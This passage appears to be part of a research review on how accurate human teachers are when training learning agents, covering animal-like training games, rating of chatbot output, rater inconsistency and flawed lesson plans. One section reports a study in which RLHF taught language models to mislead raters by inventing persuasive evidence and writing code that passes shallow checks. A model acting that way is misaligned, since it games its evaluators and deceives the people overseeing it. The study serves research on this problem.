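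Among volunteers, 125 sessions were reward-focused, 93 balanced and six punishment-focused, and in three the trainer rarely responded to anything. The researchers had recruited some of these volunteers from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behavior and ignoring bad behavior is common advice. In the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to teach this way. Among paid online workers in the studies that varied the learner's appearance, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and 59 reward-focused. Whether the learner looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference. The researchers left out workers' sessions in which the learner got less than half the task right, which may have removed some trainers who seldom responded.

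Silence from a reward-focused trainer suggests that the move was wrong, while silence from a punishment-focused trainer suggests that it was right. Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three numbers: ε is the chance of misjudging a move, μ⁺ is the chance of staying silent after a move the trainer thinks correct, and μ⁻ is the same chance after a move the trainer thinks wrong. The probabilities of silence are then:

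- after a correct move, (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- after a wrong move, εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

The table applies these formulas with ε = 0.05. It assumes that the dog can run in four directions, only one of which is right, and that the learner starts with no information about which one.

| Trainer | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a correct move | Silence after a wrong move | Chance that a move met with silence was correct |
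|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 5% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 67% |

With a balanced trainer, silence leaves the probability at 25%, where it began. With the other two, it is informative, but in opposite directions.

The researchers built a learner called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) that uses these probabilities to work out which action is most likely to be correct in each situation. SABL needs to know the trainer's strategy in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers it. If praise has already shown that running left is right when a rat comes from the left, the program can check whether the trainer tends to go silent after that move or after the alternatives. It starts with a guess at the correct actions, works out which values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ would best explain the trainer's responses,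 and uses these to improve its guess. It repeats this until the guess stops changing. At each pass, it picks the action with the highest score in each situation:

score = α × (praises − punishments) + β × (silences)

Here α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than not. The sign of β depends on the inferred strategy. It is positive if silence tends to follow correct moves and negative if it tends to follow wrong ones.

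In the first volunteer study, the dog learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that averaged feedback as numbers. The gain came from treating praise and punishment as evidence about which action was correct, not from interpreting silence, which SABL ignored because the researchers had set it to assume a balanced trainer. The second study does show the value of silence. I-SABL, which also learns from silence, learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Only 26 of the 43 participants finished training at least one dog, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

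I-SABL assumes that each trainer sticks to one strategy. In the first volunteer study, 84.7% of sessions fitted this assumption, while in 6.9% the trainer moved from a reward-focused strategy to a balanced one. One participant reported allowing mistakes while the dog was new to the task and punishing them once it had learned. For this participant, silence after a wrong move was deliberate leniency at first and became unusual later, a change that a fixed μ⁻ can't capture.

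In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried telling trainers what silence would mean, so that researchers would not have to guess. Their 26 volunteers watched recorded games of the video game Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They were silent about 30% of the time. They first judged two videos without being told anything about silence. Half of them then learned that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that they would look new.

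The learner used policy shaping, which treats feedback as evidence that an action is good and keeps it separate from the game's own rewards. If an action has received Δ more positive than negative judgments, the probability that it is good is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where C is the assumed accuracy of the trainer. The researchers set C to 0.7, close to the accuracy of the Brown workers. One positive judgment then gives a probability of 0.70, and two give 0.84. The program multiplies this by the probability that ordinary Q-learning would assign to the action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Q-learning masters these boards eventually without any help, so the average score over 1,000 games mainly measures how much the feedback speeds it up.

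| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

Human trainers did better than the simulated teacher, which surprised the researchers. The simulated teacher used one winning strategy and marked some good moves as bad because they belonged to another. Human trainers could approve of several winning strategies, so scoring their feedback against the simulated teacher's would have counted some of their most useful signals as errors.

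Telling people that silence meant "no mistake" made their feedback less useful. The instructions asked them to press the positive key only for moves they were sure were best. This comparison appears to have used only key presses, so the feedback may have been less useful just because the learner didn't receive the praise people held back.

Cederborg and colleagues also took the feedback from the first round, when people had heard nothing about silence, and changed only how the learner interpreted silence. Counting it as "good" improved the learner's scores. This worked better than counting it as "bad", even for the volunteers who had been told that silence would mean "could do better". The result seems to conflict with the rat game, where silence from reward-focused volunteers usually meant "wrong". But the recorded Pac-Man games contained mostly sensible moves, and labeling every move "good"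 worked better than labeling every move "bad". The result may therefore reflect the quality of the games more than what the volunteers meant.

### Bad teaching or misread teaching

One reading of these experiments is that people are poor teachers. They reward the wrong action when they mean to encourage the next one, reward learners for walking in circles, and change what counts as "good" partway through. Any learner would find some of this feedback hard to use. If a trainer praises a dog equally for walking toward the house and away from it, the dog can't tell from the praise where to go. Workers training reward-maximizing dogs also kept praising them in much the same way, even though it wasn't working.

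The other reading is that people teach competently and learners misinterpret them. The best evidence is that similar people, with the same instructions and the same board, succeeded when the learner treated their feedback as communication. The rat game, where the right answer is obvious and "good" has little room for other meanings, also supports this reading. Loftin and colleagues estimated that volunteers got 8.5% of their explicit signals wrong, and that workers in one of the online studies got 3.4% wrong. Both rates are far below the 32.7% at Brown, though they leave out silence, and the online figure comes from a simple task with paid workers.

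The second reading explains more of the evidence, though some signals still count as errors under it. It also means that an error rate depends on both the trainer and the assumed meaning of "good". Rescoring the Brown signals so that "good" can mean an improvement, a safe position or a reasonable detour would show how many errors remain.

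## How accurate feedback is, and what changes its accuracy

Measured error rates in human feedback range from about 3% to more than 50%, even when researchers fix the meaning of a signal and know the right answer. Much of this range comes from the task, especially how quickly people must respond and how hard the right answer is to check. Rating language model output adds another difficulty, because many questions have no right answer to compare with.

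### Judging a move or choosing one

Bignold and colleagues compared evaluative feedback with informative advice by having 20 students teach a simulated car to climb out of a valley, a standard test problem called Mountain Car. The car's engine is too weak to take it straight up the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The best policy is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. Each student got a five-minute introduction that included this solution.

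Ten students pressed one key to approve of the car's last action and another to disapprove. The other ten pressed "left" or "right" to choose its next action, and the car obeyed. Students had half a second to respond at each step, though they could adjust this, and they could also do nothing. Each taught for a single run and stopped when the car seemed to have learned or when they got tired. A later paper by the same team, *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), gives the averages:

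| | Evaluative feedback | Informative advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signals that were correct | 48.5% | 94.9% |
| Steps on which the student responded | 26.9% | 47.3% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap in accuracy (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹). The evidence on engagement is weaker. Students giving advice responded on more than twice as many steps in total (p = 0.037), but the difference in response rate has a p-value of 0.11. Bignold and colleagues call the difference in rate significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146 rather than the usual 0.05. Their threshold is also the exact p-value of another of their results. They also conclude that advisers were willing to help for longer, but they compare the groups in steps, not minutes. Most students in both groups were happy with the time they had spent.

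An accuracy of 48.5% is no better than pressing the two keys at random, even though these students knew the solution. Bignold and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to delay. If a student presses "left" one step late, the advice is probably still right, because the best direction stays the same until the car turns around. Most of the mistakes in the advice occurred where the best action changes. But a late "good" applies to the car's next action, and an untrained car keeps changing its action.

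Praising more than punishing can make this worse. On average, 66.2% of the evaluative signals were positive, and every student gave more praise than criticism. Suppose every signal arrives one step late and the car chooses the best action 45% of the time, whatever it did before. Then 45% of the praise and 55% of the criticism would be correct, giving an overall accuracy of 0.662 × 0.45 + 0.338 × 0.55, or about 48%. Students could therefore have produced the measured result either by judging every action perfectly but responding one step late, or by guessing.

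Advice had other advantages in this experiment. The students could follow one simple rule, and because the car obeyed them, they were practically driving it. Late advice would also cause errors in a task where the best action changes at every step. Timing may also help explain why the online workers at Brown, whose robot waited for an answer, made fewer errors (32.7%) than the students who judged the car (51.5%).

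### Attention, fatigue and the robot's own mistakes

Trainers also have to keep paying attention. Bignold and colleagues cite earlier work by Cakmak and Thomaz, in which a learner's constant questions led some trainers to "turn their brain off" or "lose track of what they were teaching".

In two experiments from 2012, reported in *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested ways of getting more feedback from people. Undergraduates trained a TAMER program to play Tetris, and the researchers measured how many lines the trained program could clear rather than scoring individual feedback signals. In the first experiment, 27 students knew they were teaching, while 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. The groups gave similar amounts of feedback and trained similarly good players, despite a worry that people who knew they were teaching would stop responding once the program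 played reasonably well. On both measures, a statistical comparison favored "no difference" by more than four to one.

In the second experiment, one group of students trained a program designed to make bad moves when their feedback became less frequent. A second group's program made bad moves on a schedule copied from someone else's session, and a third group's always made the move it rated best. Across all 79 students, the bad moves did not reliably increase feedback, and the programs that always made the move they rated best learned to play better. Among the students who trained their programs well, bad moves made in response to less frequent feedback did seem to draw more of it (p < 0.1), but their programs did not end up any better. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves may help little in choosing between good ones, or that frustrated trainers may give worse feedback.

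Results also varied widely between trainers. Late in training, 47 of the 79 programs cleared more than 100 lines per game and 23 cleared at most one, so the average represents very few of them. The instructions seem to affect how much feedback trainers give. In the first experiment, they told students to press a key if the program had made a good or bad move. Students gave less feedback in the second, where the instructions told them to press a key if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the program.

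Visible mistakes change the kind of feedback people give. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed 62 online participants six short videos of a robot arm making a salad. The arm did its job in two videos, but in the others it poured dishwasher pods into the bowl, tipped out an empty cup, failed to grip the tomatoes, or spilled onion. Thirty-two participants could either rate the behavior as good or bad or give an instruction such as "open gripper". The other 30 typed feedback in their own words. All participants marked the part of the video their feedback referred to.

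People marked shorter stretches of video after mistakes than after successes. Those who could choose the type of feedback gave more instructions after mistakes and more ratings after successes, and they spent longer on the mistakes. Those who typed their feedback wrote more about mistakes but took no longer to do it. The dishwasher pods were a partial exception to the preference for instructions after mistakes, since more people just pressed "bad". One explained that the problem was "more like not knowing a concept" than making a wrong movement. A few people also encouraged the robot after it failed, with comments such as "you'll get it next time", which a program could mistake for approval.

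Huang and colleagues did not measure whether this feedback was correct. But if the result from the car carries over, people tend to switch to the more accurate kind of signal when the robot goes wrong. An interface that offers only "good" and "bad" would prevent that switch.

Long or distressing work might also push judgments in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under strain may come to favor different chatbot answers than they otherwise would. Colleagues working under the same conditions might shift together, so hiring more of them might not cancel out the effect. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

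### Checking language models against a known answer

People who rate language models usually have minutes to respond, but they still make many mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 475 online workers checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The workers could search the web, and they checked about 25 sentences an hour. Compared with labels from high-quality raters, 24.9% of their answers were wrong, counting "can't confidently assess" as wrong.

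The researchers had an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, but taking the majority answer reduced the error rate only to 19.4%. If five workers each had an independent 24.9% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The workers must therefore have tended to make mistakes on the same sentences, and adding more workers would not have fixed those mistakes.

An AI fact-checker got 12.3% of the sentences wrong, but its error rate rose to 39.5% on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Those sentences were also harder for people, though by a smaller margin, and the human majority got 28.7% of them wrong. People also made fewer errors with experience, and the individual error rate fell to 17.3% in a later round with the same pool of workers.

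People who say they are experts may not give more accurate labels than people who don't. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could label "they" as singular or plural. Online workers who described themselves as experts in the English language got 31.5% wrong, compared with 31.0% for those who didn't and 19.2% for local students with expertise in English. The paper suggests that the recruitment site's description of "expertise" may not have made clear that it meant linguistics.

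### When the answer is too hard to check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score highly on a reward model, which is learned from people's ratings. If the raters overlook certain flaws, this training can teach the language model to produce them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this by comparing how often people misjudged the model's output before and after RLHF.

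In the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, saw a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces). The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and the freelancer had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The raters were more qualified than typical online workers, so a lack of skill alone can't explain their errors.

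For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments on this kind of task and one based on general chatbot preferences. Error rates rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with the first and from 40.8% to 48.2% with the second. For programming, they rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Each judgment had two possible outcomes, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time.

Training had made the models' wrong answers more convincing. People accepted 29.6% of incorrect programs before training and 47.9% afterwards. On the reading task with the first reward model, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models invented more persuasive evidence and wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to try. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs, so lack of effort does not explain the increase. The models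 were small and far behind current ones, so the exact percentages are dated. But the comparison shows that training can change how often people misjudge a model's answers, so their error rate can't be treated as fixed.

Difficulty can also make people too suspicious. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 online workers looked for false statements in short generated texts based on longer descriptions. Only 24% of them passed the attention checks. Experts reviewed a sample of the passages workers marked and found no error in slightly more than half. The paper suggests that workers marked facts as false when they couldn't quickly find them in the source. A persuasive argument seems to have led Wen's raters to accept claims they couldn't check, whereas these workers, who had been asked to look for errors, rejected them.

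Experts also miss mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and experts then checked the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

### The error rates side by side

| Study | Task | People | Reference answer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loftin and colleagues | Judge which way a dog runs | Volunteers; online workers in one study | Correct direction | 8.5%; 3.4% |
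| Wang and colleagues | Judge a robot's moves on a small board | Online workers | Best policy for the translated task | 32.7% |
| Bignold and colleagues | Judge a car's actions | 10 students | Known best policy | 51.5% |
| Bignold and colleagues | Choose a car's actions | 10 students | Known best policy | 5.1% |
| Jain and colleagues | Check sentences from a chatbot | 475 online workers | Labels from high-quality raters | 24.9% |
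| *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | Label "they" as singular or plural | Online workers without claimed expertise; local students | The study's answer key | 31.0%; 19.2% |
| Wen and colleagues | Judge answers about a long passage | 35 freelancers | Answers from people with no time limit | 40.8–42.9% before RLHF, 48.2–58.5% after |
| Wen and colleagues | Judge programs | 10 students who program | A full set of tests | 31.3% before RLHF, 45.7% after |
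| *Real-World Summarization* | Mark false statements | Online workers | Experts' review | Just over half of the marks checked |
| *EduPanel* | Find planted errors | Experts | The planted errors | 56% missed |

Comparisons are most reliable within a study, such as between the two groups teaching the car or between the same rating task before and after RLHF. Comparisons among the good-or-bad judgments of the dog, the robot and the car are the next most reliable, because each judgment was right or wrong about a single action. But those studies differ in timing and in how obvious the right action was.

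The fact-checkers and the readers both spent two to three minutes on each item. But the fact-checkers saw a realistic sample of chatbot sentences, while the readers had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between 25% and 41%. Of the last two rows, one gives the share of accusations that were false and the other gives the share of errors that people missed, so neither is an overall error rate.

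### Contradiction, disagreement and error

When someone chooses the better of two chatbot answers, there may be no correct choice to check against, but researchers can still test whether the person makes the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

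We can estimate a rough error rate from these figures. Suppose a person has a fixed preference but picks the other answer with probability e each time. Their two choices then match with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives an error rate of 20%, and the same calculation gives 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. These rates probably overstate simple slips, because some people may have changed their minds or moved to "about the same". The sample was also small, with only ten people.

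A common model of comparisons predicts that close calls will be less stable. In this model, the chance of choosing the worse option is 1/(1 + e^(βd)), where e is here the mathematical constant (about 2.718), d is how much better the other option is by the rater's own standards, and β is the rater's reliability. With β = 1, a rater is wrong 5% of the time when d is 3 and 38% of the time when d is 0.5. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on both the rater and the comparison, since someone may judge one part of a task well and another badly. They tested this version only with simulated teachers, but it fits the results above better than giving each person a single error rate.

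How people read may reveal which comparisons they find close. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters who reread a text were more likely to agree with others, while those who went back and forth between two answers were more likely to disagree. The type of question matters too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again in reverse order, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Judging similarity may depend less on personal taste than judging which answer is better.

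Judgments about harm are less stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two collections of ratings on scales that run up to 100. PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are, and PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers. When two requests in PluriHarms meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0. In PRISM, one person rated the same polite greeting from a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

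Their overall PRISM figures are harder to interpret. They report that scores for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in only 19.9% of pairs, but that the average difference across all pairs was 23.7 points. For both to be true, that 19.9% would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average, far more than the 35 points they report for repeated ratings of identical text. The PluriHarms figures do not have this problem.

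Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Nobody knows the correct verdicts, so this figure is not an error rate, and removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts. Removing inconsistent raters tended to shift verdicts toward "harmful", since the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Some of that difference may come from the scale, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers could not predict who would be inconsistent from background or personality, and they leave open whether removing such raters would produce better models.

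They argue that inconsistency has several causes, which call for different responses. A person may have no opinion about a greeting but rate it anyway because the form requires a number. Someone asked about a celebrity's character may have mixed feelings and weigh them differently each time. Two people with firm opinions may disagree because they value different things. Only slips and misreadings are clearly errors. Averaging ratings from people who genuinely disagree about values discards information.

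People can also disagree because the text they are labeling is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 online workers labeled passages from earlier social-science studies. They disagreed with one another more on passages that had divided the original human coders, which suggests that some of the passages were ambiguous. Language models agreed with the original coders more than the workers did, so ambiguity was probably not the only cause of disagreement.

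In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), online workers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. Their typical agreement with the experts was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The workers were too generous if the aim is to apply a clinical framework, but their scores may be the better evidence of which replies ordinary people find comforting.

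## Mistakes in splitting a task into parts

A bad lesson plan can make a task impossible for the strike-counting program from Brown to learn, however good the feedback is. Other learners could master the task without any plan, and a bad one only slows them down.

### What the parts have to do

The Brown program applies its templates only once per lesson. From the four objects on the board, the three templates for "eventually", "always" and "until" alone produce 20 candidates. If the program applied them again to the four objects and those 20 candidates, it would produce 600 candidates, and a third pass would produce about 365,000. Lessons prevent this growth. After one lesson, the program has five formulas to build on, and the three templates produce only 30 candidates.

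Wang and colleagues call a decomposition sufficient if the templates can build the mission from the tasks taught. A sufficient decomposition is minimal if removing any task would make it insufficient. Both properties depend on the learner as well as the plan, since a program with more powerful templates would need fewer lessons.

One mission was to patrol between a bedroom door and a bedroom window, written as the formula □◇(door ∧ ◇window). A crowd worker proposed teaching "go to the bedroom door", then "go to the bedroom window", then "go to the door, then go to the window, then repeat". Each step describes behavior that a trainer can recognize and judge, and each can be translated into a formula.

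Under the published templates, however, this plan needs one more lesson. Nesting the two visits and repeating them takes two templates, so the program needs a separate lesson for "go to the door, then the window". With that lesson added, the plan is sufficient and minimal.

Another worker's plan for the same mission began with "learn the geography of the home", continued with finding a clear path, and ended with "return and repeat". The program can't learn anything from the first step, because no single move is right or wrong when the goal is to learn the geography. The Brown program also already has a map, so it doesn't need this step, though a person new to the house might well start there.

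Plans can go wrong in five ways, shown here for a patrol between the table and the fridge:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the Brown program |
|---|---|---|
| Vague part | "Learn the geography of the home" | No formula matches the lesson |
| Missing part | Nobody teaches "go to the fridge" | The program can't build "table, then fridge" |
| Oversized part | The trainer goes straight from the two single visits to the whole patrol | The patrol is two templates away, so it isn't on the list |
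| Superfluous part | The trainer also teaches "go to the charger" | The mission is still learnable, but the lists get longer |
| Misordered parts | "Table, then fridge" comes before "go to the fridge" | The task isn't on the list when its lesson begins |

An unnecessary part does the least harm. If the program already has eight formulas, a ninth adds 16 candidates from the "until" template to the list. Any of the other mistakes can keep the mission off the list altogether.

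### Planning without a robot

The worker who wanted to teach geography took part in a study in which 20 people imagined training a home robot for five missions. Wang and colleagues asked whether they would teach each mission directly or start with easier tasks, and if so, which ones. The workers saw floor plans because people in a pilot study had found the missions too abstract. Two researchers independently translated each proposed skill into a formula and resolved disagreements with a third researcher. If a description didn't seem to name a trainable skill, they marked it uninterpretable.

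Workers listed an average of 3.4 skills per mission, and about a third of these (1.2) were uninterpretable. Twenty people planning five missions each should have produced 100 plans, but the researchers report only 75 and don't explain the difference, so the true share could be higher or lower. If they dropped the least usable plans, the true share was higher. The workers also got no response to their plans and knew little about what the robot could already do.

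A follow-up study removed both handicaps. Another 20 workers planned five similar missions by choosing from a menu of five to eight skills, drawn from the common answers in the first study. After each choice, they learned whether the skills picked so far gave the robot the foundation it needed. They averaged 7.6 attempts per mission, of which 3.0 were wrong or unnecessary.

Workers chose skills better than chance. With an average menu of 6.6 skills, they took 7.6 attempts, while choosing at random would have taken 21.3. If about 4.6 of the random attempts were useful, as with the workers, nearly 17 would have been wasted, more than five times as many as the workers wasted. Workers also wasted 1.55 fewer steps on their fifth mission than on their first (p < 0.05).

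Participants got the menu and the feedback together, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. With a menu of common, trainable answers, people don't have to put a step into words, so they avoid most vague steps. They still have to choose and order the steps, which they seem to have done fairly well once they could see their mistakes.

### Teaching from one's own plan

In the mission study, 63.4% of the workers' decompositions were sufficient, and the other 36.6% lacked something the program needed. 50.1% were minimal, so about 13% were sufficient but included an unnecessary part. The two published figures, 63.4% and 50.1%, don't correspond to whole numbers out of the 59 runs. They may be averages across missions or include plans that workers later revised.

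Twelve workers got the mission "go to the table, then to the fridge". Eleven of them taught "go to the table", "go to the fridge" and then the whole mission, and all 11 succeeded. The twelfth did not teach "go to the fridge", so the program had no formula to nest inside "go to the table", and the mission never appeared among its candidates.

One worker took too large a step in the mission "reach the charger while avoiding the table, then go to the chair". The worker planned to teach "go to the table", "go to the charger", and then the entire mission. The last lesson therefore added both avoiding the table and going to the chair, and the program couldn't learn both at once. It could have built the mission from "go to the chair" and "reach the charger without touching the table", but the worker had taught neither. The other seven workers on this mission reached a similarity of at least 0.8.

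An insufficient plan often led to a passable result. About 90% of sessions reached a similarity of 0.7. Even if all the other sessions had insufficient plans, roughly three quarters of the sessions with insufficient plans must still have reached 0.7, assuming that the 90% figure and the share of insufficient plans describe the same runs. But 0.7 is a low threshold, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often sessions with insufficient plans reached 0.9.

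In 25 of the 59 runs, the robot learned the final mission better than at least one of its parts. The way the program stores and scores formulas may explain this. When a lesson ends in a tie, its score reflects only the worse formula, but the program keeps both. Suppose a lesson on "go to the fridge" ends in a tie between ◇fridge and ◇charger. The lesson scores only 0.35, but the program can still use ◇fridge to build "table, then fridge" in the next lesson. A failed lesson also does no harm if it was unnecessary, and strikes from one lesson don't carry over to the next.

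Live teaching also lets people repair their plans. Two workers realized that the robot was not learning a skill they had proposed, revised the skill, and completed the mission.

### When the plan is only a shortcut

Many learners can learn a task without lessons, but lessons can help them learn it faster. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, studied a virtual dog that followed commands such as "move the red bag to the yellow room". The dog could learn such a command directly, but it should need less feedback if it had already learned from simpler commands what "red bag" and "yellow room" meant.

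Online workers chose practice tasks for the dog from a grid of 16 environments. They watched a simulated trainer teach the dog using their plan, and had to redesign the plan at least once. The researchers excluded 15 of the 95 participants for finishing in under five minutes or submitting only single-task plans. The remaining 80 each contributed a first and a final plan, and these plans averaged 3.4 practice tasks.

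After this practice, the dog needed significantly less feedback to learn the target command than it did from scratch, with all three of Peng and colleagues' simulated trainers. With the one they call the correct trainer, people's plans reduced the total feedback on average, even counting the practice tasks. Excluding the people who put in the least effort probably improved the averages. Because simulated trainers gave all the feedback, the result doesn't show how planning mistakes and feedback mistakes combine.

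Learning from scratch is also a weak baseline, since almost any sensible practice might help. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) compared subgoals suggested by people with random ones. Ten people, half of them graduate students in computer science, each marked two subgoals on a map of four connected rooms and two more in a pinball maze. Five others, amateurs in computer science, described how to teach a robot arm to pick up an object and carry it to a target.

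The agent received a bonus for reaching the subgoals in order. If c is the number of subgoals reached before a step and c′ the number reached after it, the program adds γηc′ − ηc to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor and η sets the size of the bonus. In the four rooms, γ was 0.99 and η was 0.01, so reaching the first subgoal added 0.0099 to the reward, and each step after that subtracted 0.0001 until the agent reached the second. Because the count never falls, the agent can't walk back and collect the same bonus again, as a dog can when its owner rewards every step toward the house. The bonus also leaves the best policy unchanged.

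Okudo and Yamada also tried a naive version of the bonus, which assigns the value η to the subgoal itself. An agent then gains 0.0099 when it reaches the subgoal and loses 0.01 when it leaves.

| Task and measure | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No subgoals | People's subgoals, naive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: episodes until a run took under 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
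| Pinball: episodes until a run took under 3,000 steps | 15.0 | 23.8 | 51.7 | 39.8 |
| Robot arm: training rounds until 60% of attempts succeeded | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

In the rooms and the maze, people's subgoals were not reliably better than random ones. People put many of their subgoals in the doorways between the four rooms, but about 65% of random positions in the rooms also lay on a best route, as did about 20% in the maze. For the robot arm, no random subgoal lay on a best route, and people's subgoals were significantly better than random ones at the 60% mark, although their advantage over using no subgoals was not significant. All five people gave the same two subgoals for the arm, which were to reach a position from which it could grasp the object and then to grasp it.

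The value of a non-expert's plan therefore depends on how easy it is to find a useful part by luck, and at least as much on what the learner does with the plan. In the four rooms, the naive bonus made the same advice very harmful instead of slightly helpful. Okudo and Yamada also made the job easier by asking for exactly two subgoals in the rooms and the maze, so nobody there had to decide how finely to split the task.

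### Gaps that trainers don't notice

People who teach by demonstration also have to decide where one part of a task ends and the next begins. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), 16 people, 14 of them new to teaching by demonstration, taught a robot a long manipulation task and marked the end of each subtask with a key-point. One person placed seven key-points and skipped three. When that person later had the robot do the first half of the task alone, it strayed so far from the intended path that they gave up and reset it. On the next attempt, they let the robot do only the first two subtasks alone and demonstrated the rest again. This is a single case, but it shows that an omission can stay hidden until the robot acts without help.

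Some AI learners don't need the trainer to split up the procedure, but the trainer still has to cover every kind of case. In *AI2T* (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2024), people built tutoring programs for school arithmetic. They solved a few problems step by step, then marked each step the program proposed on new problems as right or wrong. The program worked out the structure of the procedure from these examples. The goal was a tutor that accepted every correct next step and no incorrect ones on 100 new problems.

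In the second of two studies, ten people each built two tutors. Nine were graduate students and one was a professional who built teaching software. Six of the ten were not programmers. Eight taught a fully correct tutor for adding three-digit numbers, and five did so for fractions. The median time was 22 minutes per tutor.

Weitekamp and colleagues traced the failures on fractions to two causes. Three people seem to have stopped after too few practice problems (13 on average, compared with 18 for the five who succeeded), and their tutors handled 89%, 96% and 99% of situations correctly. Two people made teaching mistakes that they didn't catch, and their tutors handled only 40% and 39%. For addition, the researchers had chosen the first seven problems, which may be why nobody failed there through lack of variety. The choice of problems matters because a trainer who never includes an awkward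 case can't see the tutor get it wrong.

People who could explain themselves in words also had trouble with missing cases. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) asked 20 competitive soccer players without a programming background to teach tactics in mixed reality. The players acted out a move with virtual teammates and opponents while explaining it aloud. An OpenAI model that handles images and text turned this into a program. The players then saw the program as a flow diagram and a simulated performance.

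Ten players' programs scored above 80% on at least one of the study's two measures. Nine of these players had stated the purpose of their actions, and seven had described more than one possible outcome, such as shooting if there was an opening and passing if there wasn't. Among the weaker programs, three came from players who hadn't explained their reasons and four from players who hadn't considered other outcomes. A player who knows the game may not think to say what to do when the shot is blocked, so the program has no branch for it.

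Players could correct the diagram and the performance once each, though most gave only one correction in total. Kim and colleagues measured completeness as the share of boxes and arrows in the player's sketch of the tactic that also appeared in the program's diagram. They measured correctness as the player's score for the simulated performance, based on a checklist.

| Measure | Average before correction | Average gain | Players in the comparison | One-sided p-value |
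|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 76.6% | 16.7 points | 12 | 0.03 |
| Correctness | 70.3% | 6.9 points | 18 | 0.10 |

The clearer gain in completeness may partly reflect how the researchers defined it. A program scores higher for including the parts in the player's sketch but isn't marked down for unnecessary ones. A quarter of the players complained that complex diagrams were hard to read and often had redundant boxes and arrows. The players also drew their sketches after seeing both versions of the diagram, which could have influenced what they drew.

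Seven of the 20 players improved neither measure. For four of them, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system didn't show the player which condition. One player ended a correction with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model processed this as part of the tactic and cut the program short.

### Editing a plan that a language model wrote

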